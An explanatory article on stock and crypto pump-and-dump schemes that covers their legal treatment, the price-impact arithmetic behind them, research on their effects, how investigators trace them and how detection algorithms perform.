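The interpretation does not replace *Howey*. According to Venable's *New Paradigm for Crypto Assets* (2026), courts need not follow it, and it does not settle how state securities laws apply. A judge could still find that a particular meme coin was a security, but the SEC has committed to enforcing the law in line with its interpretation, so it is unlikely to ask a judge for that finding.

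A pump-and-dump in such a token can still be illegal. The wire fraud statute covers lies told over the internet to obtain money, whatever the victim is buying. State fraud and consumer laws may apply too. The SEC and CFTC note that some non-security tokens could count as commodities. The CFTC's Rule 180.1, modelled on Rule 10b-5, would then apply. It bans fraud and manipulation in the sale of commodities as well as in futures.

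In March 2021 the CFTC used this power to bring a pump-and-dump case against the software entrepreneur John McAfee and an associate, Jimmy Watson. It alleged that they secretly bought tokens including dogecoin, promoted them to McAfee's large Twitter following as long-term investments, and sold them for more than $2 million as prices rose. McAfee died that June and Watson later settled, so the case never reached trial.

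Most of the other provisions in the table don't protect someone who buys a token that isn't a security. Section 9(a)(2) doesn't apply, and wire fraud requires deception, so a group that openly recruits people to buy such a token together is harder to charge than a group that does the same with a penny stock. Section 17(b) doesn't apply either. The SEC used it in October 2022 against Kim Kardashian, who had posted about a token called EMAX without disclosing a $250,000 fee and who agreed to pay $1.26 million. That case depended on treating EMAX as a security, and under the 2026 categories the SEC would have to establish that from the issuer's promises to buyers.

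Congress may change these boundaries. The Clarity Act would divide oversight of token markets between the two agencies, but the Senate failed to advance it on September 15, 2026, with Democrats and a few Republicans opposed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The motion to take up the bill failed 49 to 50, and the bill was still awaiting action in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

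## How false claims move a price

An investor who sues over a pump-and-dump has to prove that the deception caused a loss, and the defendant will usually reply that the stock would have risen and fallen anyway. A false claim raises a price only by persuading people to buy, because their orders push the price up. The effect of those orders can mostly be worked out with arithmetic, which also shows where the organiser's profit comes from.

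### Price impact, and a scheme in numbers

Price impact is the change in price that a purchase or sale causes. The simplest model makes it proportional to the size of the trade:

change in price = λ × net shares bought

Albert Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) models how orders move a price. The dealers who fill orders can't tell which ones come from people with private knowledge, so they protect themselves by raising the price a little for every share that traders buy. The price change equals λ (lambda) times net shares bought, which are the shares that impatient traders buy minus the shares they sell. With a single round of trading, λ equals the uncertainty about the share's value divided by twice the usual size of uninformed trading, both measured as standard deviations. If those are $1 and 500,000 shares, λ is $0.000001 per share, and an order for 400,000 shares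 moves the price by 40 cents. In a stock with a hundred times as much uninformed trading, the same order would move it by 0.4 cents.

Suppose an organiser picks a $1.00 stock with that λ, buys 400,000 shares, and spreads false claims that lead outsiders to buy another 1,600,000.

| Step | Shares | Price | Average price | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser buys | 400,000 | $1.00 to $1.40 | $1.20 | Pays $480,000 |
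| Outsiders buy | 1,600,000 | $1.40 to $3.00 | $2.20 | Pay $3,520,000 |
| Organiser sells | 400,000 | $3.00 to $2.60 | $2.80 | Receives $1,120,000 |
| Outsiders sell | 1,600,000 | $2.60 to $1.00 | $1.80 | Receive $2,880,000 |

The organiser gains $640,000 and the outsiders lose $640,000. The dealers on the other side of these trades break even.

Without the claims, the organiser's buying would push the price from $1.00 up to $1.40, and the organiser's selling would push it back down to $1.00. The average price would be $1.20 both ways, so the round trip would earn nothing before commissions and lose money after them. Aggarwal and Wu (2006), in *Stock Market Manipulations*, call this the "unraveling problem".

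More generally, if the organiser buys Q shares and outsiders then buy N, the organiser's gain is λ × Q × N. The organiser's own effect on the price cancels out, so the profit per share equals the rise that the outsiders caused, $1.60 here. If no outsiders buy, the gain is zero however many shares the organiser buys.

The timing of the trades matters too. Suppose the outsiders buy only 400,000 shares, and the organiser sells 400,000 at the same time. Net buying is zero, so the price stays at $1.40. The organiser still makes $80,000, and the outsiders lose that amount when their own sales push the price back down to $1.00. A promotion can therefore succeed without visibly raising the price while it runs, because the outsiders' purchases hold up a price that the organiser's sales would otherwise push down.

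The zero-profit round trip depends on purchases and sales having equal and opposite effects on the price. Allen and Gorton (1991), in *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information*, argue that purchases may move the price more. People often have to sell because they need cash, but buyers can usually choose when to buy, so a purchase is more likely than a sale to come from someone with information. If sales had half the impact of purchases in the example, the organiser could buy until the price reached $1.40, sell everything while it fell only to $1.20, and make $40,000 without telling anyone anything. Real price impact also isn't strictly proportional to order size, which can create other ways to profit from trading alone.

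### Why anyone buys

False claims work best where the truth is hard to find. WAMEX Holdings, a New York company whose shares traded over the counter, planned to run an electronic stock trading system. It announced that a private investment group had provided about $6.9 million and that its executives had extensive experience in investment banking. Between December 1999 and June 2000, the share price rose from $1.375 to as high as $22. The SEC alleged, in Aggarwal and Wu's summary, that the company had received only a fraction of that money, all of it from fraudulent stock sales, that it had no regulatory approval for the trading system, and that the executives' banking experience consisted of jobs at boiler rooms. The people behind the scheme made over $24 million by selling 6.9 million shares. An outsider might have discovered the missing approval with some effort, but had almost no way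 to check the funding.

Checking a claim also takes about the same work whether the investment is large or small. Someone putting $500 into a stock will not spend three days on research or hire an accountant. A fund with $5 million to invest would find the research worthwhile, but it couldn't put that much into a microcap without driving up the price it pays. The investors with the most reason to check are therefore mostly absent from microcaps, where checking is needed.

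In a larger stock, sceptics would sell short, planning to buy the shares back after the collapse, and their selling would hold the price down. In *Spam Works*, a study of stock promotion by email, Frieder and Zittrain (2007) calculated that shorting the promoted stocks and buying others would in theory have earned nearly 8% per campaign. But they note that an ordinary investor could not easily have borrowed the shares to short. Even a short seller who is right about the stock can lose heavily if the price doubles before it falls. Because few sceptics can trade, the optimists set the price. These limits on short selling probably also help explain why 84.5% of the SEC manipulation cases in Aggarwal and Wu's sample involved pushing a price up and fewer than 1% involved pushing one down.

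Momentum investors, some of which are now programs, buy because the price is rising and don't need to hear the false claim. Aggarwal and Wu model a similar group, called information seekers, who have no direct knowledge of the company and try to infer from prices, trading volume and rumours whether somebody else does. Information seekers usually make prices more accurate by spreading what informed traders know. When a manipulator may be present, however, they compete with one another to buy the manipulator's shares, so having more of them can make manipulation more profitable and the price less accurate.

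Some buyers suspect a scheme and join in anyway. In the worked example, the outsiders who bought the first 400,000 shares paid an average of $1.60 a share. If they sold immediately after the organiser, at an average of $2.40, they would make $320,000 and the remaining outsiders would lose a total of $960,000. A buyer who expects to be early can therefore have a sensible reason to act on a claim they think is false. Frieder and Zittrain found that many senders of promotional emails disclosed in the fine print that they were about to sell, and people still bought. The researchers could not tell how many of those buyers believed the email and how many were betting that others would.

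### How a promoter stays believable

Even a rational investor can lose money to a manipulator. Suppose a share is worth $1, or $3 if the company is about to receive a takeover bid. Someone starts buying heavily, and other investors put the chance that this buyer knows of a bid at 60%. They now value the share at $2.20 (60% of $3 plus 40% of $1), so a buyer who knew nothing can sell to them at a profit. Investors who pay $2.20 lose $1.20 a share if there is no bid and gain 80 cents if there is one. At those odds they break even on average, so they would do no better by ignoring every large purchase.

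Allen and Gale (1992) proved in *Stock-Price Manipulation* that an uninformed trader can profit by buying shares and reselling them at a higher price, even when all traders are rational, as long as the others think the trader might be informed. In Aggarwal and Wu's extension of the model, honest informed buyers sell at the same stage as manipulators, so selling does not identify a trader as a manipulator. Spreading a false claim exploits the same uncertainty and costs less than a large purchase. Investors weigh the chance that the claim's source is truthful, so they may buy at a low enough price even if they think the claim is probably false.

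False claims can move a price only if some claims are true, since nobody would pay for a tip if every tip were a lie. An individual promoter who wants people to keep listening must also tell the truth some of the time. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) studies insiders and market gurus who make repeated announcements. Because private information is noisy, even honest insiders are sometimes wrong, so the public can't treat a false prediction as proof of a lie. A dishonest insider can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

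Suppose, for illustration, that honest promoters are right 70% of the time and dishonest ones 40%, and that readers initially give a newsletter a 50% chance of being honest. If they update correctly, one wrong tip lowers that chance to 33%, and five wrong tips lower it to 3%, leaving the newsletter with little credibility. If two of the five tips were right, the chance is still 28%, which may be enough for the promoter to sell the next batch of shares. A promoter who expects to need an audience again therefore has a reason to include some real information among the lies.

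*Rumors* (Van Bommel, 2003) models an investor who has real information but too little money to profit fully from it. She buys what she can and then spreads a vague rumour. Her followers know that the news is good but not how good. If the share is worth $1.50, they may bid it up to $2, and she can then profit again by selling to them at a price she knows is too high. As Aggarwal and Wu describe the model, she can also gain by sometimes pretending to have information when she has none. The rumours are still informative on average, and both she and her followers make money at the expense of people trading for unrelated reasons.

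In an ordinary pump-and-dump, by contrast, the followers lose. Van Bommel's model, like Benabou and Laroque's, fits a newsletter writer or an influencer with a reputation to protect. It fits anonymous spammers, or anyone who can open a new account after each scheme, much less well. Such promoters don't need a good record if enough readers are inexperienced or are gambling on other people's reactions.

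Later work has also found reasons for a rumour-spreader to tell the truth. In Daniel Schmidt's *Stock Market Rumors and Credibility* (2020), a trader who has to sell soon can benefit from being honest, because a believable rumour gets good news into the price before the sale. Schmidt found some support for this in newspaper reports of takeover rumours. Takeovers usually involve companies that other investors investigate, so the result may not apply to a company that nobody follows.

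The enforcement record fits the idea that manipulators need to seem informed. Brokers were involved in 64% of Aggarwal and Wu's cases, and company executives or directors in 48%. But both groups also have easy access to cheap shares, and the SEC may find them easier to identify than an anonymous promoter, so the figures are not proof that credibility explains why they appear so often.

### Separating the claim from everything else

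To find out how much a claim moved a price, researchers have to estimate what the price would have done without it. The standard method is an event study. The researcher fixes the date of the claim and uses an earlier period, often several months of daily prices, to measure how the stock normally moves with the market. That gives an expected return for the day of the claim:

expected return = α + β × market return

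Here β measures how strongly the stock follows the market, and α is its average daily gain or loss when the market is flat. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. If β is 1.5, α is zero and the market rises 2% in a day, the expected return is 3%, so a stock that rises 12% has an abnormal return of 9%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

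This removes the market's movement but not the effect of real news about the company. To remove that, the researcher searches filings, press releases and news reports, and drops any event that coincides with a genuine announcement. Later prices also help, because a price that rose on a false claim should fall back after the buying stops, while a rise caused by true good news should last.

An abnormal return of 9% is weak evidence that a promotion moved a stock's price if the stock often moves that much on ordinary days. In Aggarwal and Wu's sample of manipulated stocks, the standard deviation of daily returns averaged 24% in the year before the manipulation began, so a 9% abnormal return in such a stock would not be unusual. Over 100 unrelated events, the standard deviation of the average falls to about 2.4%, and an average abnormal return of 9% would be strong evidence that promotions affect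 prices. An event study is therefore much better at showing this general effect than at showing that one post moved one microcap, which is what an individual investor has to prove in court.

Thin trading also makes the last recorded price unreliable. If buyers are offering 50 cents for a share and sellers want 60, that price can jump by 20% merely because a purchase followed a sale. Frieder and Zittrain therefore used the midpoint between the two quotes for their main comparisons. They also found that their stocks had an average β of roughly zero against an index of very small companies, so subtracting the market's movement made almost no difference. They relied mainly on comparisons with similar stocks that nobody had promoted.

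### What happened to prices

Aggarwal and Wu collected 142 manipulation cases from the SEC's announcements of lawsuits between January 1990 and October 2001. Nearly 56% involved spreading rumours, and in about 55% the manipulators bought shares in the market before selling them. The median scheme lasted 202 days. Full price records existed for only about 50 to 60 of the stocks, depending on the test. Since the SEC's announcements did not show when the manipulators switched from buying to selling, Aggarwal and Wu divided each scheme's duration in half. On average, prices rose 221% between the period before the manipulation and its first half, and another 174% between the first half and the second. Over the year after the manipulation ended, they fell 27%.

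These figures are good evidence that manipulators sold at much higher prices than they paid, but a poor guide to the size of a typical scheme. The manipulated stocks beat comparable ones by an average of 6.11 percentage points per day. A few extreme stocks probably pulled the averages up, since a stock that gained 6% every day would rise more than a hundredfold in four months. The sample also contains only schemes that the SEC found and pursued, and the SEC is more likely to notice a price that triples than one that rises 5%. Over half of the cases involved rumours, but many also included wash trades or attempts to corner the supply of shares, so the averages don't isolate the effect of false statements.

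Frieder and Zittrain identified promoted stocks from spam emails rather than relying on the SEC. They collected 1.8 million spam emails from one author's inbox and from a newsgroup where people around the world reported spam. A program picked out 75,415 messages that looked like stock promotion, and the researchers checked groups of them by hand. This left more than 500 promoted stocks, all quoted on the Pink Sheets, an over-the-counter system with no listing standards of its own. The researchers matched the emails to prices from January 2004 to July 2005 and compared the promoted stocks with a pool of 525 others from the same system.

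From the day before a campaign began until its busiest day, the promoted stocks gained 0.70 percentage points a day more than the comparison group. From the busiest day until two days after the emails stopped, they trailed that group by 1.06 points a day. In the more heavily promoted half of the campaigns, a spammer who bought the day before and sold on the busiest day would have made 4.29% before costs. Someone who bought at the close on the busiest day and sold two days after the campaign ended would have lost 5.37%.

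These numbers are small compared with Aggarwal and Wu's, but they are probably closer to the usual result of an email campaign, because the campaigns were not chosen for their success. Even the most heavily promoted stock traded only about $37,000 worth of shares on its busiest day of promotion. The researchers estimated that if 10 million people had received the emails and each buyer had spent $100, about 36 recipients per million would have bought. Spammers could still profit because sending the emails cost very little. However, Frieder and Zittrain never saw the spammers' own trades, so the 4.29% is what a spammer could have made by trading at closing prices. Anyone trading a large block of such a thinly traded stock would probably have done worse.

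Thomas Renault ran a similar test for social media in *Market Manipulation and Suspicious Stock Recommendations on Social Media* (2017), using sudden bursts of Twitter messages about over-the-counter microcaps between October 2014 and September 2015. LeCompte reports in *Pump-and-Dump via Twitter* that the stocks beat an index of very small companies by 6.5% on the day of the burst, then lost 2.5% relative to it over the next five days. The reversal may have been partial because the sample mixed promotions with real news, which people also post about, or because inflated prices take longer than a week to fall.

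In *Social trading, correlated retail investing and non-fundamental speculation*, a discussion paper from Germany's central bank, Russ (2025) studies small investors who buy and sell the same shares at the same time because they follow the same influencers and message boards. Their combined orders have a larger effect on prices, and professional investors such as hedge funds can exploit this. Oninvest's *Dangerous unity* reports that Russ used data on how closely customers of the broker Robinhood traded in step, and calculated that trading in step raised small investors' losses by an average of 5.1% compared with trading independently, so a loss of $100 would become about $105.

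The calculation comes from a model fitted to real data and does not test the effect of false claims. It shows that small investors can lose money by buying or selling together even if nobody has lied to them. But when Russ allows for two rounds of trading, a small amount of social trading makes shares easier to trade and prices more accurate. The newest direct measurements of promotion are for crypto tokens. *Don't You Know, Pump it Up! Investigating Cryptocurrency Manipulation in Telegram-Driven Activity* (2026) records average rises of 9.98% in under 15 minutes, followed by losses of more than 14.84% for people who bought at the peak.

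### Stocks that were already rising

The hardest problem for all of these studies is that promoters choose which stock to promote and when. A promoter may prefer a stock that has just gone up, because a rising price makes the claim easier to believe. Suppose a stock rises 5% on Monday for unrelated reasons, and a promoter sends emails in response on Tuesday. The stock gains another 1%, then loses 6% by Friday. An event study that starts on Monday will count the full 6% rise as an effect of the promotion, even though most of it came before the emails. The fall is also ambiguous, because sharp rises in thinly traded stocks often reverse without any promotion.

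Frieder and Zittrain acknowledged that spammers may have been acting "immediately after an independently occurring upward tick in price". To test whether this explained the later fall, they matched each promoted stock with a very small NASDAQ stock that had risen by about the same amount over the same days. The promoted stocks still did significantly worse afterwards, so an ordinary reversal is unlikely to explain all of their losses.

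The comparison can't show what caused the initial rise, because the researchers chose matching stocks that had the same rise. The rise is also the weaker half of their evidence. It was borderline statistically significant in the main comparison, although clearer against some other groups of stocks, and part of it may have come from spammers buying shares for themselves. Heavier promotion on a given day brought in more trading but not reliably higher returns. Frieder and Zittrain attribute this to spammers selling to the new buyers at the same time, as in the version of the worked example where the price stays at $1.40.

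Matching on past returns does not control for everything a promoter may know. Someone who follows obscure stocks closely might recognise a rise that is about to collapse and choose that stock for this reason. The later fall would then reflect the promoter's judgement as well as the promotion. Assigning promotions to stocks at random would separate the two effects, but no researcher could lawfully do this with false claims in a real market. In an individual case, the best substitutes are the exact time of each message and the organiser's trading records, which can show whether the price moved before anyone outside the scheme could have read the claim.

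### What the buyers lost

Price studies have to assume when investors bought and sold. *Who Falls Prey to the Wolf of Wall Street?* (Leuz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) instead uses actual purchases, combining a list of pump-and-dump schemes with the trading records of more than 110,000 individual customers of a major German bank. The final version, which *Management Science* published in August 2026, covers 470 schemes. Nearly 8% of active investors had bought into at least one, and participants lost nearly 30% on average.

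That loss is more than five times the one Frieder and Zittrain calculated, but the two are not directly comparable because the email study assumed that everyone sold within days, while real investors can hold a collapsed stock for months. People who find a scheme through social media may also be slow to sell. *The Role of Twitter in Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dumps* (Ardia and Bluteau, 2023) found that investors who relied on Twitter sold late and lost significantly more than other participants. The 8% applies to active customers of one German bank, so it does not measure the share of all investors who fall for such schemes, in Germany or elsewhere.

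Leuz and colleagues also found several types of participant, including speculating day traders, who they think should not count as victims. An investor's portfolio and past trading predicted participation better than demographics did. The effects on participants also lasted beyond the immediate loss of money. Leuz and colleagues conclude that the usual disclosures will not deter all of these investors. A warning that a stock may be part of a pump-and-dump could protect someone who believed the false claim, but a day trader who hopes to sell before the crash may have bought the stock for that very reason.

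## How investigators find a scheme in market records

Event studies can show that promotions raise prices on average, but an investigator has to explain one rise in one stock and then connect it to particular people. No single organisation holds all the records needed, so investigators work largely by following leads from one set of records to the next.

### From a price jump to a plan

An inquiry into the earlier hypothetical scheme, in which 600,000 shares were bought at 50 cents, would probably begin with a surveillance alert, an automatic notice that trading or messages match a pattern associated with misconduct. Exchanges use surveillance software to monitor their own markets, FINRA uses it across markets, and brokers use it to monitor their customers. Here, the alert would be for price and volume far above their recent averages. An analyst would look for an ordinary cause, such as a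 company filing or news about a competitor, and might well close the alert at that point.

If nothing explains the rise, the analyst looks for promotion and notes exactly when each message appeared. Public posts and advertisements are easy to collect, but outsiders can't search an encrypted chat group, so investigators depend on members who come forward. The Washington State Department of Financial Institutions asks victims to keep unedited screenshots, chat logs, timestamps and trade confirmations, which together can link a particular message to a particular purchase.

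The investigator then asks who owned the stock before the promotion and sold during it. Trading records might show that one account bought 600,000 shares over several quiet weeks and sold them all during the promotion at an average of $2. That is suspicious, but a long-term shareholder who simply sold when the price rose could leave a similar record. It is more suspicious if the same account did this in four other promoted stocks. If the organiser acquired the shares privately, they appear in the records of the transfer agent, the firm that keeps a company's list of registered shareholders.

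A careful organiser spreads the shares across accounts in the names of relatives or shell companies. Investigators link these accounts through shared phone numbers, logins from the same internet address, or deposits from the same bank account. Accounts that repeatedly trade within seconds of one another may also be controlled by the same person, although strangers who follow the same chat group also do this.

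Trading records show what people did, but most of the charges also require proof of what they knew or intended. The best evidence of that is usually a message or a payment. The SEC can subpoena brokers and banks, and criminal prosecutors can also get search warrants for phones and email accounts. A payment from the largest seller to the promoter a week before the first post is hard to explain innocently. Sometimes the timing of a person's public posts and trades is enough, as it may prove to be in the Atlas Trading case.

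| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and volume | Exchanges, FINRA, data vendors | When trading became unusual | Whether real news or a fad was the cause |
| Posts, advertisements, chat logs | Platforms, group members | What readers were told, and when | Whether the writer believed it |
| Orders and trades by account | Brokers, the consolidated audit trail | Who bought before the promotion and sold during it | Whether the seller was just lucky |
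| Shareholder register | The transfer agent | Who got shares privately | Whether this was ordinary fundraising |
| Account-opening and login records | Brokers | Whether one person controls several accounts | Whether relatives share an address or a computer |
| Payments and private messages | Banks, email and phone companies, the suspects | An arrangement between seller and promoter | Little, if the messages are explicit |

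### The consolidated audit trail

Investigators used to find out which accounts had traded by asking one broker after another. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, regulators took almost five months to publish a full report on the trading. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build a single database of orders, called the consolidated audit trail. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020.

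Brokers and exchanges must report, by 8 a.m. on the next trading day, every step in handling an order, including its receipt, any changes, and its execution or cancellation. These records cover listed stocks and options and over-the-counter shares, but not tokens on crypto exchanges. Each customer has a code that stays the same at every broker, so an investigator can search for customers who bought a stock in the month before a promotion and sold during it, whichever US brokers they used.

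The database contains less personal information than its designers intended. Critics objected that a file on every American investor would attract hackers and give the government too much insight into people's finances. The SEC dropped Social Security numbers from the plan in 2020, and in February 2025 it told brokers they no longer had to report names, addresses or years of birth for individuals with a US tax number. Investigators can still use the code to see that one person traded through five brokers. To learn who the person is, or that two customers share an address, they may now have to go back to the brokers. This mainly delays an inquiry, since brokers must supply names on request. The trail's funding has also been less secure since July 2025, when a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's order on how the industry should pay for it.

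A bigger gap appears when the traders are abroad. A Hong Kong broker may trade for hundreds of its customers through one account at a US firm, so the trail may show only the broker. To get the customers' names, the SEC has to ask that broker or its regulator. Chinese law bars firms from giving securities records to foreign regulators without official permission.

### The cross-border schemes of 2025 and 2026

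Many recent schemes, which officials also call "ramp-and-dump" schemes, have used small Asian companies that had just listed their shares in New York. In Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts*, a former SEC official said that a listing on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange gives a stock "the patina of a real company".

One of the larger cases concerns China Liberal Education, a company listed on Nasdaq. According to the Justice Department, people posing as US investment advisers approached victims through social media and told them to buy the stock. Its price collapsed at the end of January 2025. By mid-March, prosecutors in Chicago had charged seven people and seized about $214 million.

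In September 2025 prosecutors in Virginia charged a financial adviser and the co-chief executive of Ostin Technology, another Nasdaq company. Ostin's stock had lost more than 90% of its value in one day less than three months earlier. Prosecutors alleged that associates of the two men had obtained shares at steep discounts through sham deals, then sold them to victims whom fake advisers had recruited online. If that is right, the company's records of whom it issued shares to would be central evidence.

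The SEC has often acted before it could name anyone. On September 5, 2025, it set up a Cross-Border Task Force to investigate manipulation and other violations involving foreign-based companies, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Announces Formation of Cross-Border Task Force to Combat Fraud* (2025). Later that month it suspended trading in QMMM and Smart Digital. Unknown people had been promoting the stocks on social media, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Latest SEC Trading Suspensions Should Be a Wake-Up Call for Foreign Issuers* (2026). When it suspended trading, the SEC had publicly identified an abnormal price and a promotion, but not the sellers.

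The SEC can suspend trading in a stock for up to ten business days without showing that anyone broke the law. By April 27, 2026, it had suspended trading in 14 Asia-based companies that had gone public in New York within the previous two years, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Bloomberg Government reported that the exchanges then kept some of the stocks halted for months. A halt protects people who haven't bought yet, but it also prevents existing shareholders from selling, and they may include the victims whose complaints started the inquiry.

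In December 2026 the SEC also charged Nasdaq, which will pay $8 million for failing to comply with a listing rule when it reviewed applications from microcap companies, according to Newsfile's *SEC Charges Nasdaq for Failure to Comply With Listing Rule* (2026). Four days later the SEC announced charges against 26 people and 8 firms. The charges involve cross-border fraud and other misconduct, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Charges 26 Individuals and 8 Entities in Cross-Border Fraud Crackdown* (2026), so the total is not a count of pump-and-dumps.

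Detection took anywhere from days to years, depending on what counts as detection. The SEC could suspend a stock while the price was still high, and prosecutors charged the China Liberal defendants within about six weeks of the crash. That speed is unusual, since the SEC (2026) has said that fraud cases often take two years or more to produce results. It gave this as one reason for its low totals in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, when it filed 456 enforcement actions of all kinds, down 22% from the previous year according to Cooley. Because cases take so long, these totals are a poor measure of how much manipulation took place that year.

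### Teaching a program to raise the alert

No analyst can watch thousands of stocks and tokens at once, so researchers have tried to automate the alert that starts an inquiry. Much of the published work is on crypto tokens, because their price data is easy to get and many organisers announce their pumps openly on Telegram.

These studies report two main measures of accuracy. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real schemes that the detector catches. Lowering the threshold for an alert usually raises recall and reduces precision. The F1 score combines the two measures and is high only when both are high.

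Kamps and Kleinberg (2018) published an early detector that needs only hourly prices and volumes. The program averages a coin's closing price and trading volume over the previous 12 hours. It flags the current hour if the highest price is at least 5% above average and volume is at least 300% above average, and then checks whether the price falls back. Over 20 days on five exchanges, it flagged 2,150 possible pumps, and the price fell back after 75% of them. With looser thresholds of 3% and 25%, it flagged 9,668, and the price fell back after 90%. A later fall is weak evidence of fraud, because a volatile coin that has just risen 3% will often fall again without any manipulation.

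Kamps and Kleinberg had no list of confirmed schemes, so they couldn't calculate precision or recall. They illustrated their method with four pumps that chat groups had announced. The method caught two and missed the other two because their prices kept climbing for too long.

In *The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme* (2019), Jiahua Xu and Benjamin Livshits tried to predict which coin a pump would target before its organisers announced it. They collected 412 pumps from Telegram. Organisers usually announce the time and the exchange in advance but keep the coin secret until the last moment, which left about 300 candidates for each pump on the exchange Cryptopia. Xu and Livshits trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, on features such as each coin's total value and its recent price changes. The most useful features were a coin's total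 value and its return shortly before the announcement, which suggests that organisers were buying in advance.

In a test on 60 later pumps, the model picked nine coins, and organisers pumped all nine, so its precision was 100% and its recall 15%. Nine correct picks are too few to show that precision would stay that high. The model also had an advantage that a stock investigator lacks, which was advance notice of each pump and its rough timing.

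*The Doge of Wall Street* (La Morgia, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to detect pumps from the market orders that members send when organisers reveal the coin and they race to buy it at any price. The exchange's data didn't label these orders, so the researchers inferred them by grouping trades that took place in the same millisecond, which they called "rush orders". They divided trading into 25-second blocks, measured how much rush orders, volume and price varied over the preceding seven hours, and trained a random forest on 317 announced pumps. It reached a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 91.2%. With 5-second blocks it was faster, but its recall fell to 72.9%.

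They also tested Kamps and Kleinberg's 5% and 300% thresholds on the same pumps. The thresholds caught 93.2% of the pumps, but only 38.9% of the alerts were correct. Prices and volumes jump for many reasons, while a sudden burst of people buying at any price is much rarer.

More recent work also uses the messages that organize pumps. In *PumpSense*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) read 283,017 posts from 39 Telegram pump groups and marked the 2,246 that started a pump. They trained models on older posts and tested them on newer ones. A simple model based on word counts caught 88% of the announcements with a precision of 71%, while a slower language model caught 78% with a precision of 89%. Pump announcements have a distinctive vocabulary. For example, "minutes left" appeared in 41% of them and 2% of other messages. These announcements are also better evidence than a price chart because they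 record an intention to trade together.

The same study casts doubt on some earlier datasets. Researchers had often identified the target coin by searching a message for known ticker symbols. On 420 test announcements, this method identified none of the coins correctly, because some tickers, such as FOR and AT, are also common words. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 identified 96% of the coins. All 39 groups were already known for organising pumps, so the word-count model would probably raise many more false alarms on ordinary chat, where "minutes left" might refer to a football match.

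Mongardini and Mei (2025), in *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, applied the investigator's sequence to meme coins. They began with 707 tokens that had more than doubled in price over three months. To find wash trading, they first looked for days when volume rose more than 500% while the price barely moved, which produced 3,264 suspicious cases. They then used blockchain records to see which wallets had traded. Only 1,014 cases (31%) still looked like wash trading, usually because a wallet had bought and sold almost identical amounts on the same day.

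Anyone can look up those wallets, but the equivalent check on a stock requires access to confidential account records. Even so, a wallet doesn't identify who is behind it. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, couldn't tell from public wallets whether software or a human had started the trades of supposedly autonomous agents.

To find pump-and-dumps, Mongardini and Mei looked for a price rise of more than 50% within a day, with volume up more than 500%, followed by a fall of more than 30% and a collapse in volume. They found 91 cases across 60 of the tokens they studied. The median rise was 144% and the median fall was 56%. More than half of these tokens had earlier shown signs of wash trading, so fake volume may be a useful early warning.

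Their best-known figure, that 82.6% of the 707 tokens showed suspicious activity, needs more caution. Many of these tokens qualified only because ten holders owned over 30% of the supply, which makes manipulation easier but doesn't prove it. Counting only tokens with signs of wash trading, or of tiny purchases that sharply raised the price, leaves 311 of the 707, or 44%. They also did not measure precision or recall against confirmed cases.

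| Detector | Tested on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamps and Kleinberg, 5% and 300% thresholds | 317 announced pumps | 38.9% | 93.2% |
| Xu and Livshits | 60 announced pumps on one exchange | 100% | 15% |
| La Morgia and colleagues, 25-second blocks | 317 announced pumps | 98.2% | 91.2% |
| Mahrous and Di Pietro, word counts | 420 announcements in pump groups | 71% | 88% |
| Mahrous and Di Pietro, language model | 420 announcements in pump groups | 89% | 78% |

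### Why most alerts are wrong

High scores like these can mislead, because precision depends on how common schemes are in the data. Suppose a regulator monitors 10,000 stock-days (one stock on one day), and 10 of them involve a scheme. A detector catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100. The regulator gets about 109 alerts, of which 9, or about one in twelve, are right. To make half the alerts right without missing more schemes, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 1% to less than 0.1%.

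Most of the separation of real schemes from false alarms happens in the later steps of an investigation. Suppose an analyst checks each alert for a recent promotion, and finds one in 90% of the real schemes but only 5% of the false alarms. That leaves about 8 real schemes and 5 false alarms, so more than half of the remaining alerts are correct. In practice the check would help less, because a stock that jumps on real news also attracts excited posts.

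The La Morgia detector would have the same problem outside its test. The test used only three days of trading around each pump, so every coin in the data was about to be pumped or just had been. The detector's scores imply about 5 false alarms in roughly 900 days of trading. At that rate, an exchange with 385 markets, as Binance had in late 2018, would produce about two false alarms a day. Xu and Livshits recorded a pump on Binance about once every four days. On these rough figures, perhaps one alert in ten would be right. Quiet coins might cause fewer false alarms than recently pumped ones, which would improve the ratio.

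*Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (Mehta, Musgrove and colleagues, 2026) cites industry estimates that more than 95% of alerts from rule-based monitoring are false, in a field that includes money laundering as well as market abuse. In the paper's test, half of one model's alerts were correct when it wrongly flagged 15% of innocent accounts. But 20% of the accounts in that test were suspicious. If only one account in a thousand were suspicious, about one in 250 of the same model's alerts would be correct.

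### The shortage of reliable examples

A detection program learns from examples, and confirmed examples of stock manipulation are scarce. Prosecuted cases have the best evidence, but a program trained on them may learn to find only schemes that are easy to catch. Innocent examples are just as hard to confirm. In fiscal 2025 the SEC closed 1,095 investigations that it did not count among its enforcement results, but it would be wrong to label all of those suspects innocent. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) sensibly takes its positive examples from documented enforcement cases and treats all other days as unverified.

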